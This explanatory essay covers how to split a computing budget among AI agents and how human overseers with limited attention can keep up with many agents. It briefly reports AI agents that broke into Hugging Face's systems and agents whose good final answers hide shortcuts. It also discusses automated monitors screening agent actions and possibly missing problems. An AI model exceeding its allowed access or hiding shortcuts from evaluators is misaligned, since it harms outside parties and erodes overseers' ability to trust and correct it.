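# Dividing a Fixed Computing Budget Among AI Agents, and Overseeing Many Agents with Limited Attention

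## What is budgeted and what runs short

A large language model takes in text, produces text in response, and stops. A language-model *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software carries it out (a web search, an edit to a file, a test of a program), and the result comes back as text that the model uses to write its next command. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when something outside stops it. This is close to the definition in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also requires a goal, a memory that persists, access to an environment, and a "policy generator", which works out a course of action while the agent runs. An ordinary program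 follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so someone can estimate how much computing it will use. Agents need budgets mostly because nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will need for a task such as finding a bug, or whether it will succeed at all.

Many systems now put several agents on one piece of work. A *controller*, usually a language model itself, holds the computing budget, assigns tasks and decides how much of the budget each *subordinate agent* may use. In Anthropic's research product, the controller reads the user's question, writes a plan, starts subordinate agents that search in parallel, and combines their results. Without guidance on how many agents to use, early versions started 50 for simple queries, so Anthropic instructed the controller to use one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

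The *overseer* is the person or model that checks the agents' work and can stop or correct them. A controller may also be the overseer, but the two jobs use different resources, and an arrangement that gives one job enough can leave the other with too little.

### What a budget can cap

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. A cap on tokens therefore limits spending, but only approximately, because token prices vary by model and some tools charge separate fees.

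Elapsed time is a separate resource, and controllers often use more tokens to save it. Agents working in parallel can finish sooner than a single agent doing the same work, but they seldom use fewer tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents used about 15 times as many. Those ratios describe one company's traffic on its 2025 models and may not hold for other companies or models.

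A controller can also cap tool calls. Anthropic's guidance allows 3 to 10 calls for simple fact-finding and 10 to 15 for each agent in a direct comparison. A cap on calls is crude, since one call may use a hundred times as much compute as another, but it is easy to apply and stops an agent that keeps searching for a source that does not exist.

The *context window* is the most text a model can take into account at once. Unlike the other resources, it cannot be enlarged by spending more money. Anthropic's controller saves its plan to a separate memory at the start, because the system cuts off any text past 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan. Starting more agents adds more windows, but each agent can use only its own, and the controller still has to fit all their reports into its own window.

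Another resource is the time of whoever reads the results. Foster also includes risk, so a budget might limit the probability that an agent makes an error nobody can undo.

Foster also distinguishes a limit from a budget. An operating system enforces a limit by killing the program that exceeds it. An agent has to reason about its budget, and should simplify its approach, accept a rougher result or ask for more as the money runs down. Killing an agent when it reaches a limit can also be too late, because an agent that rents servers or calls paid services may have run up the bill before anyone looks. Foster therefore wants enforcement to predict spending and to run in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent, where the agent's reasoning cannot override it. This is more a research programme than a finding, since by Foster's own account the components exist in older systems work but nobody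 has yet put them together around an agent.

### Diminishing returns

The first dollars of a budget usually buy the most work, which makes the budget harder to divide. Suppose a program has 16 known bugs and an agent starts with the ones that look easiest. It fixes eight bugs with the first 10 dollars, four with the next 10, two with the next 10, and one with another 10. The 15 fixes cost an average of 2.67 dollars each, but the last one cost 10 dollars.

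Economists call the extra quality that the next unit of budget buys the *marginal return*. Here it has fallen from eight bugs to one. A controller with other jobs waiting should look at the marginal return and ignore the average, and the rule for splitting a budget builds on this idea. Real agents progress less evenly. One may spend nine dollars on a bug without result and find the cause with the tenth, so the controller has to estimate a marginal return that it cannot observe directly.

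### Twelve agents and one reader

Take twelve coding agents that share 100 dollars across three jobs. Job A rewrites a module, a self-contained part of a program. Job B fixes known bugs. Job C updates the documentation. A model acts as controller and one engineer acts as overseer. Each agent submits 5 changes an hour, and the engineer needs 6 minutes to read a change well enough to accept it or send it back. (The numbers are invented, and round on purpose.)

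The agents produce 60 changes an hour. The engineer can read at most 10 an hour, or one in six, and only with no breaks, meetings or other work. Over an eight-hour day, the agents would submit 480 changes, and at least 400 would go unread.

So two things are scarce here. One is the budget for producing work. The other is *oversight bandwidth*: how much information about the agents' work an overseer can take in and act on per unit of time. Money relieves the first. Suppose the budget doubles and the controller starts twelve more agents. Production goes to 120 changes an hour, the engineer still reads 10, and the share with a reader drops to one in twelve. In general, with *N* agents (two or more) the engineer can read at most

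10 / (5 × *N*) = 2 / *N*

of what they submit. Two agents are enough to fill the engineer's hour. From the third agent on, extra agents add nothing to the number of changes that a person has read. (How many agents one overseer can keep usefully at work, the *fan-out*, depends on more than this division.)

Policy determines what happens to the other 50 changes. If every change must be read before it enters the product, they wait in a queue, and most of the 100 dollars has been spent on work that is not yet in use. If changes may enter unread, there is no queue, but errors may go unnoticed. Hiring more readers would help, but one hour's output takes six hours to read, and six hours of an engineer's time costs well over 100 dollars in any rich country, so in this example reading the changes costs more than producing them.

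More computation does not have to make matters worse. The controller could spend the extra money on having each agent test its work and discard weak attempts, so that each submits 2 changes an hour instead of 5. The twelve agents would then produce 24 changes an hour, and the engineer could read about 40 per cent of them. But larger budgets are usually spent on producing more changes, which overloads the engineer.

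Leaving agents' work unread matters because the work is not reliably good. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. A change that takes an agent twelve minutes is much smaller and presumably succeeds more often. Still, an overseer who skips five changes in six is relying on that success rate, so someone should measure it first.

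### Where the two ideas come from

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He thought that designers of information systems mistakenly assumed information was scarce and built machines to deliver more of it, when their users were short of time to read.

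Simon cautioned that a computer or a new department lightens the load on the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent that searches dozens of web pages and returns a paragraph meets this condition, and Anthropic similarly describes its search agents as a means of compression. A coding agent of the kind in the example adds to the engineer's load by producing five new items an hour.

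Foster applies the argument directly to agents. An overseer may be able to supervise one agent closely but cannot do so with hundreds, and so has to choose which agents to look at and which decisions should wait for a person.

The production side also goes back to Simon, to his earlier work on *bounded rationality*. Real decision-makers have limited information, time and computing power. They cannot compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*. Later AI researchers turned this idea into a calculation. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a step of thinking as an action that is worth taking as long as the expected improvement in the decision outweighs what is lost by using the time. A controller dividing 100 dollars among twelve agents faces the same choice for each agent. In Foster's version, an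 agent must also weigh how much of a person's attention to use on a decision, so the calculation covers both scarce resources, computing and attention.

### The scale in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers, among other things, how well the company oversees the agents on its own systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* report that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, about 370 per second. An automatic monitor screened each action before it took effect and blocked roughly one decision in 47,000.

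People saw almost none of this. Mint reports that a second automatic system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 a week reached a human. These are the company's own counts, and referrals would be few whether the agents behaved well or the monitor missed problems. Either way, at this scale machines select the few transcripts that people read.

In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used 23,000 dollars' worth. List prices are what customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be quite different. The median works out to 100 dollars an hour around the clock, so the budget in the example is an ordinary one.

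The best evidence of how this affects the people in charge comes from a study of Anthropic's workforce, which the company published on 16 October 2026. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research organisations. Those hours measure computing and tool use, which may not be useful work. The Russian-language report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) gives the study's estimate that, in some teams, reading all the output of interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week. That shortage of time is milder than in the example, where a full week covers a sixth of the output, but the estimate excludes whatever the agents produced when running unattended.

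In interactive sessions, Claude spent around 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Some of that must be time when people had left a session open and gone home, so the figure overstates the shortage of attention by an unknown amount. One engineer's description of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention," quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, is harder to dismiss as evidence of a shortage.

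Human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by the middle of 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported. The Decoder connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. If writing a feature takes three days and reviewing it takes one, even instant writing would make the whole job at most four times faster. This may understate the problem, because the law treats the amount of review as fixed. Code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer at Anthropic rose about 5.1 times between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Financial Express. If the commits stayed the same size and people read all of them, each engineer's share of the reading rose by the same factor.

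Outside evaluators face the same shortage. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators now need to examine the whole record of an agent's actions, because a good final answer can hide a shortcut, but that they struggle with the volume of those records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators used other agents to search the logs for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

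## Deciding whether to divide the work among agents

A controller with 100 dollars can give twelve agents 8.33 dollars each or give one agent the whole sum. With twelve agents, part of the money goes to reading twelve sets of instructions, writing twelve reports and merging the results. A single agent avoids this duplication and merging. So a controller should decide whether to use subordinates at all before working out how to split the budget.

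Job B in the running example, a list of bugs, is easy to divide if the bugs are unrelated, because twelve agents can each fix one without communicating. Job A, rewriting one module, is harder to divide, because when one agent changes how the module stores its data, it changes what every other agent has to write. Most of the research concerns cases like Job A, where several agents work on one task and have to share information.

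The evidence is easy to misread because groups of agents usually use more resources than single agents. A group that uses five times the tokens and scores a little higher may do so only because of the extra tokens. An *equal-budget comparison* allows each system the same amount of a stated resource, which rules out extra use of that resource as the explanation. Other resources may still differ. For example, two systems that do the same amount of thinking can differ in how much they read, what they cost and how long they take.

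### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that at equal budgets one agent should do at least as well as a group. Call the correct answer *Y*. Call everything the single agent has in its context *C*: the question, any documents, and its own reasoning so far. In a group, some agents see only messages, *M*, that other agents wrote from *C*. Whatever *M* reveals about the answer came from *C*, so

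I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the *data processing inequality*, a standard result of information theory. Processing data can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

The lowest error rate achievable in guessing *Y* from *C* is also no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. A reader who has *C* can write the same messages, apply any method that guesses *Y* from them, and be right exactly as often.

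The loss is easy to picture. An agent reads a 3,000-line log and reports that the program crashes at login. The line that explains the crash stays in the log, and the agent that has to write the fix never sees it. (Reports to an overseer lose information in the same way.)

But the inequality assumes an ideal reader, and language models overlook facts in long contexts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. Tran and Kiela write *C̃* for the degraded context that a model effectively uses. The inequality guarantees that *C* is at least as good as *M*, but not that *C̃* is, so a short, accurate message can be more useful than a long context that the model only partly uses.

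The argument also assumes that everything relevant is already in *C*. An agent that runs a test or opens a new file adds information that was not in *C*. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a related theorem by Ao and colleagues, under which a group cannot outperform a central decision-maker with the same information unless its members receive new signals. In practice, a single agent can often run the same test or open the same file, so tools alone are a weak reason to divide the work.

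### Results at equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on Qwen3, a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and two versions of Gemini 2.5. They used questions that require linking several facts, drawn from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections, and kept only the MuSiQue questions with four links. They gave each system the same budget of *thinking tokens*, the reasoning text a model generates before its answer, and varied that budget from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

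The single agent spent the whole allowance in one call. The five group designs divided it:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, and agents work through them in order, each passing its result on.
- Parallel subtasks: agents work on separate parts at the same time.
- Parallel roles: two agents try to answer, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- Debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
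- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all models and both sets of questions.

| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
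| Debate | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Ensemble | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent leads every group by at least three points. At 10,000, it is level with three of them and falls behind in some combinations of model and dataset. On MuSiQue with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, it scored 42.8 per cent and debate scored 45.8. The word "outperform" in the paper's title is therefore fair for middling budgets but overstates the result for large ones. A tie still favours the single agent, because a group is more complicated to build.

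The exception is the 100-token column, where most of the groups win. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in any design. A plausible reason for the groups' lead is that prompts and final answers do not count as thinking, so agents can reason in the messages they write to one another without using up the budget. This accounting helps the groups at every budget, because reading each other's messages does not count either.

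The Gemini models also used much less than their token allowance. On the four-link questions with 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 thinking tokens as a single agent, depending on which system got the question right, and between 483 and 565 in the sequential design. The single agent did better with about half as many thinking tokens. Of 1,175 questions, it correctly answered 124 that the sequential group got wrong, and the sequential group correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong.

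Tran and Kiela tested the limit of their own argument by deliberately damaging the context. When they replaced 30 per cent of its tokens with random words, the single agent stayed ahead of the sequential group. At 70 per cent, the group was clearly better. Blanking out tokens gave a similar reversal. Deleting tokens did not, and neither did adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is the closest of the four to what an agent encounters in ordinary work. So the context had to be badly damaged before dividing the work helped. The test used short factual questions, and a coding agent that has worked for three hours may degrade its own context in ways the test did not cover.

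### Several agents or several attempts

A controller can use more computation on a question without having agents talk to one another, by running the same agent several times and taking the most common answer. This method is called *self-consistency*. If a group of agents that discuss the question gives no better answers than this method, their discussion is adding nothing.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies, many of which had compared a group of agents with one agent answering once. In 123 comparisons, the group won on those terms and the same study also reported a single-agent result from repeated sampling. Against repeated sampling, 53 of the 123 wins disappeared. Only 15 of those 53 had been statistically significant by the usual standard, so many were never clear wins. Across all 474 comparisons with a baseline that used repeated sampling or a matched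 budget, the groups scored 0.042 lower on average, or about four percentage points.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows how the effect arises. One agent answering once got 67.0 per cent right. Five agents that debated got 71.5 per cent, and a plain vote among five answers, taken before any debate, got 74.7 per cent. Debate looks helpful when compared with a single answer, but it used more computation than the vote and lost part of the vote's gain.

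Even a vote among five is too weak a rival, because a debate costs more than five answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent samples the same tokens would buy. Let a prompt take *c* tokens and an answer take *ℓ*, so that one sample costs *c* + *ℓ*. With *K* agents and *T* rounds there are *KT* calls, each with a prompt and an answer. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest messages of the other *K* − 1 agents, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

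*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *r* = *ℓ* / (*c* + *ℓ*).

For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this is 10 + 10 = 20. The fair opponent for that debate is a vote among 20 answers. For the twelve agents of the example it would be 24 + 66 = 90, because the reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. (In dollars the number would be somewhat lower, since providers usually charge less for tokens that a model reads than for tokens it writes.)

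Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran a test of this kind with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 hard multiple-choice questions. Five agents debating for three rounds got 56.7 per cent right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1 per cent right with about 14,000 tokens, a difference well within the margin of error. The debaters ended unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions, against 2.4 per cent for five agents that never communicated, so agreement after a debate gives an overseer much weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement among independent agents does.

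The audit did not sample the literature at random. Six of its nine studies were designed to check claims about groups of agents, and one of the nine is Tran and Kiela's, so the audit and that study are not independent evidence. The only study with a positive average, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), compares voting, self-revision, debate and a "mixture of agents" (where a later model combines the drafts of several earlier ones) over a range of compute budgets. Groups were more efficient once their settings were well tuned, and the mixture did best. In the audit, the study's average lead for groups was two percentage points, based on two comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read off published curves. A well-tuned group may well beat a vote on some tasks, but whoever builds the group should have to show that it does.

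Voting requires answers that can match, so it doesn't work for code, because two agents won't write the same module. A developer can instead have several agents attempt the whole job independently, then keep the version that passes the most tests or have another model read all the attempts and choose one.

### The case for dividing

The best-known argument for using a group of agents comes from Anthropic's June 2025 report on its research product. A group led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 models as subordinates, beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched for them one after another and failed, but the group succeeded after dividing the companies among its agents.

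The comparison did not hold the budget equal, since a typical group used nearly four times as many tokens as a typical single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, against 4 times for the single agent). In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that groups work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

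This is also a reasonable argument for dividing the work, though sceptics read it as a concession, because a single agent cannot always make use of a larger budget. In Tran and Kiela's tests, the single agent gained less than one point when its budget rose from 1,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens. An agent that has filled its context window cannot read another hundred web pages however large its budget is, but eleven more agents can. If the answer is worth the price, a controller may sensibly choose a design that can make use of 100 dollars over one that stops improving at 10. Anthropic also warned that groups suited tasks with many independent directions and did badly where agents had to share context, and it gave most coding as an example of work with few parallel parts. That warning concerned the models of early 2025, but the later studies mostly support it.

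Long tasks are a better reason to divide the work, because on them a group can outperform a single agent with the same budget. Anchan and Sen treat a task as a chain of steps that fails if any step fails. A single agent's context grows with each step, which makes it more likely to fail the next one. They call this the attention tax. A fresh agent starts with a short context but has only the information in its predecessor's summary, and they call the resulting loss the handoff tax. Dividing the chain helps when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff tax it adds. It never helps if the model's accuracy does not fall as its context grows.

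Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for a new agent takes 300. A fresh agent fails on about 1 per cent of steps. Without a handoff, the failure rate rises to 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth. Each handoff lowers the chance of finishing without an error by about 2 per cent. With these values and a new agent after every five transactions, that chance is as follows.

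| Transactions | One agent | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose those values to be plausible. They then measured the actual values for one language model on a ledger task, using only single-agent runs and runs with one handoff. From these measurements, they predicted that dividing the work would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps, and would also do better at 20, 50 and 100. It did better at all three, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. That is a good result for a simple model, but it covers only one task and one language model, and they did not test chains of around 10 steps, where the advantage should shift to division.

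A single agent can also get a fresh context by summarising its finished work, dropping the details and continuing, which has the same overhead as a handoff to another agent. Either way, long tasks need a good place to stop and summarise. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that made a million moves in the disc puzzle Towers of Hanoi without an error. The system gave each agent one move and put each move to a vote. In that puzzle, a few lines describe everything the next agent needs to know, but a half-rewritten code module is much harder to summarise.

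Another large gain may not have come from dividing the work. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that a division of labour designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on a long-context task from 57.0 to 96.5. Anchan and Sen list this result as evidence for dividing, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes it to tools that the single agent did not have.

#### When no agent can see everything

The data processing argument applies only when one agent could hold all the evidence. Sometimes that isn't possible, for example when one agent can see the salary records, another can see the medical records, and no rule permits combining them. Then one agent's evidence can reach another only through messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves the converse, that discussion can't add information if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share. Discussion may still help by making the agents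 think more, but repeated attempts do that too.

Agents are bad at pooling evidence even when they need to. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, each of five agents saw four shared facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two private facts that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a vote without communication on nearly the same budget and 25 per cent for guessing among the four candidates. The agents disclosed all the private facts in only 6 per cent of cases. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The agents ran on a small model, and agents running on a stronger one would presumably share more.

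Capability may not be enough, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight widely used models in a setting where helping a teammate had no downside for the helper and the instructions explicitly asked for it. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. A controller should therefore put the evidence in one context if that is legal and physically possible, and otherwise tell each agent exactly which findings to pass on.

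#### Finishing sooner

Equal-budget comparisons usually leave out how long the work takes. Anthropic cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90 per cent, partly by starting three to five subordinates at once and partly by letting each one use several tools at once. A single agent can also use several tools at once, so not all of the time saved came from dividing the work. The controller waited for every subordinate in a batch to finish before going on, so one slow search could hold up the rest.

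How much time dividing the work saves depends on who needs the result. A program that can use the result immediately gets the full benefit of a tenfold speed-up, but if an engineer has to read every change first, the speed-up mostly increases the number of changes waiting for review.

### What coordination costs

Researchers at Google and MIT ran the broadest experiment on the design of agent groups (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* tested nine models in five designs, and its third version covers 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and fixing real software bugs. In the *independent* design, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the *decentralised* design, agents debated. In the *centralised* design, a controller assigned work and checked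 the results. The *hybrid* design added direct messages between the controller's subordinates.

| Design | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tasks solved | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

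The centralised design took almost four times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a single agent and solved the same share of tasks. Kim and colleagues say they gave all the designs the same number of reasoning tokens, but by their own figures a single agent achieved about three times as much success per token as the centralised group. Since the success rates were equal, the group must have used about three times as many tokens in total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the study as matched on iterations only, which seems right. If so, the groups had more tokens to use and still did no better on average.

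The number of turns was roughly 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents, so doubling the agents about triples the turns. The formula gives 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning once there are more than three or four agents. That limit is probably too strict as a general rule. The curve fits averages that hide large differences between designs, and in a separate test of up to nine agents, one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven.

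The error amplification figures in the last column measure extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' records that this extra work was 17.2 times the single-agent level without a central controller and 4.4 times with one. The difference in failed tasks was much smaller, with independent agents failing 63 per cent and single agents 53 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers accounted for other coordination overhead, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict performance. The independent agents also did not vote on their answers, so the comparison favours the central controller. The results support having a person or program compare the agents' outputs before combining them, but they do not show that a controller makes a group four times safer.

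Whether a group does better than a single agent depends most on the kind of task, which averages hide. In financial analysis, the centralised group solved 63.1 per cent of tasks against 34.9 for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One subordinate could read company filings while another read the news, and neither needed the other's results. In the Minecraft planning tasks, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Crafting a wall took one agent three moves. A centralised group divided the job among three agents, but only one did necessary work. Another looked up the recipe, which was instant, and the third checked an inventory that every agent could see.

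In software engineering, all four groups did worse than the single agent, by 2 to 15 per cent, a result closer to Minecraft's than to finance's. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability when paired up to share work." The two figures come from different tests and need not agree, but both are evidence against dividing Job A.

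Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. In their regression, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent improves, and the estimated benefit reaches zero at that point. The threshold is imprecise because the starting benefit could not be distinguished from zero. Some results also don't fit the rule. Debate still helped slightly on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and a central controller made results worse on command-line tasks, where single agents succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

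The direction is more trustworthy than the number, and the researchers put it in the title when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones solve more of these tasks alone, which should leave fewer worth dividing. But people also give newer models longer tasks, and Anchan and Sen expect division to help with long tasks.

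### A short test for when to divide

Start with one agent. Let it try a sample of the tasks with the full budget, and look at how it fails. If it mostly succeeds and nobody is in a hurry, keep it. Otherwise the remedy depends on the failure:

- If it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, pay for more independent attempts and choose among them by a vote or by tests.
- If it makes more mistakes late in a long task, look for a point where a short summary can carry everything the next stage needs, and start a fresh context there. The same agent can continue, or a new one can take over.
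- If the material does not fit in one context window, or access rules keep it apart, give each agent a part and specify what it must report.
- If it works but takes too long, divide only the pieces that do not depend on one another, and check first that someone can use the results sooner.

The next step is to compare the group with a single agent that has the same budget and tools and is allowed repeated attempts. If the group does not do better, it makes sense to return to the single agent.

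In the running example, Job A goes to one agent, or to a few agents that each rewrite the whole module, after which the controller keeps the version that passes the most tests. Job B is split by bug, with bugs in the same file going to the same agent. Job C, the documentation, describes code that Job A is still changing, so an agent that starts on it immediately will probably have to write parts of it twice.

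## Dividing a fixed budget among tasks

Jobs A, B and C share 100 dollars, minus anything the controller reserves for checking. An equal split gives each job about 33 dollars, which is probably too much for the documentation and too little for the rewrite. A better rule is based on diminishing returns.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose the next dollar would add 0.010 to the quality of Job A but only 0.001 to the quality of Job C. Moving a dollar from C to A then raises total quality by about 0.009. It also narrows the gap, because a job's marginal return falls as it gets more money and rises as it gets less. The controller can keep moving dollars until the next one would add the same amount of quality to every job that has any money. After that, no move between jobs helps, and if returns diminish on every job, no other split is better. Some jobs may end up with nothing, because even their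 first dollar would add less quality than a dollar adds elsewhere.

This comparison needs a single scale of quality. Someone has to decide how much perfect documentation is worth compared with a perfect rewrite, because it can't be calculated from a formula.

The controller also needs to know how quality grows with spending. A convenient curve is

quality = *a*(1 − e^(−*bx*))

where *x* is the money spent on the job. The ceiling, *a*, is the quality that the job approaches but never quite reaches. The speed, *b*, determines how soon it gets close: half the ceiling takes 0.69/*b* dollars and 90 per cent takes 2.3/*b*.

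The curve is exact for one common kind of work, in which an agent makes independent attempts at a job, each costing *c* dollars and passing the tests with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the same curve with *b* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. The ceiling is the value of a version that passes. For example, a 10-dollar attempt that passes 18 per cent of the time gives *b* = 0.02.

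The marginal return is the slope of the curve, *ab*e^(−*bx*). It starts at *ab* and falls from there. Setting it equal to a common value λ for every job and solving for *x* gives

*x* = max(0, (1/*b*) ln(*ab*/λ))

The "max" sets the amount to zero for jobs whose first dollar adds less than λ to total quality. The λ at which the amounts add up to the budget is the *shadow price*. It is roughly what one more dollar would add to total quality, so it helps in deciding whether to ask for more money.

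### Three jobs and 100 dollars

Here are invented curves for the three jobs.

| Job | Ceiling *a* | Speed *b* | First dollar buys | Dollars to reach half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrite | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 35 |
| B: bugs | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 14 |
| C: documentation | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 7 |

The shadow price isn't known in advance, so the controller searches for it. The formula allocates less than the budget when the price is too high and more when it is too low. The right price lies between zero and 0.04, since at 0.04 even B gets nothing. The controller tries the middle of that range, keeps the half that must contain the right price, and repeats.

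| Price tried | A | B | C | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0200 | 0 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 17.9 | lower the price |
| 0.0100 | 34.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 73.4 | lower it |
| 0.0050 | 69.3 | 41.6 | 17.9 | 128.8 | raise it |
| 0.0075 | 49.0 | 33.5 | 13.9 | 96.4 | lower it |
| … | | | | | |
| 0.0072 | 51.3 | 34.4 | 14.3 | 100.0 | stop |

At the end of the search, A gets about 51 dollars, B 34 and C 14. Total quality is 1.53, against 1.42 under the equal split. Nearly all the gain comes from moving 19 dollars out of the documentation, which at 33 dollars had already reached 96 per cent of its ceiling.

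Small mistakes in the split lower the total only slightly. Moving 5 dollars from A to B lowers it by about 0.006, and moving 10 dollars lowers it by about 0.023, so doubling the mistake roughly quadruples the loss. A controller can therefore use rough curves, provided it detects large differences, such as a job that is almost finished.

With a budget of 15 dollars, A gets nothing, B gets about 12 dollars and C about 3. A, the rewrite, can reach the highest quality of the three, but it improves slowly at first. Its first dollar would add only 0.020, and the marginal returns on B and C are still above that when the money runs out. This split gives a total quality of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for equal shares and 0.26 for spending everything on A.

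As the budget rises from zero, the first 5.75 dollars go to B alone. By then B's marginal return has fallen to 0.030, and C starts to get money too. A starts to get money when the budget reaches about 18 dollars. After that, each extra dollar is split into 62.5 cents for A, 25 for B and 12.5 for C. A gets the most because its marginal return falls most slowly. Engineers call this kind of solution *water-filling*, because water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor covers the deepest parts first.

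### When stages depend on each other

Dropping the rewrite makes sense only if the other two jobs are useful without it. They would not be in a chain where each stage works from the output of the one before. For such chains, *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) multiplies the qualities of the stages instead of adding them.

A plain product would fall to zero whenever one stage got none of the budget, so the controller could never skip a stage. They avoid this by giving each stage the quality 1 − *a*e^(−*bx*), which starts at 1 − *a* and rises towards 1. The value of *a* measures how much neglecting the stage reduces quality. If *a* is 0.3, the stage passes on 70 per cent of the quality even with no budget.

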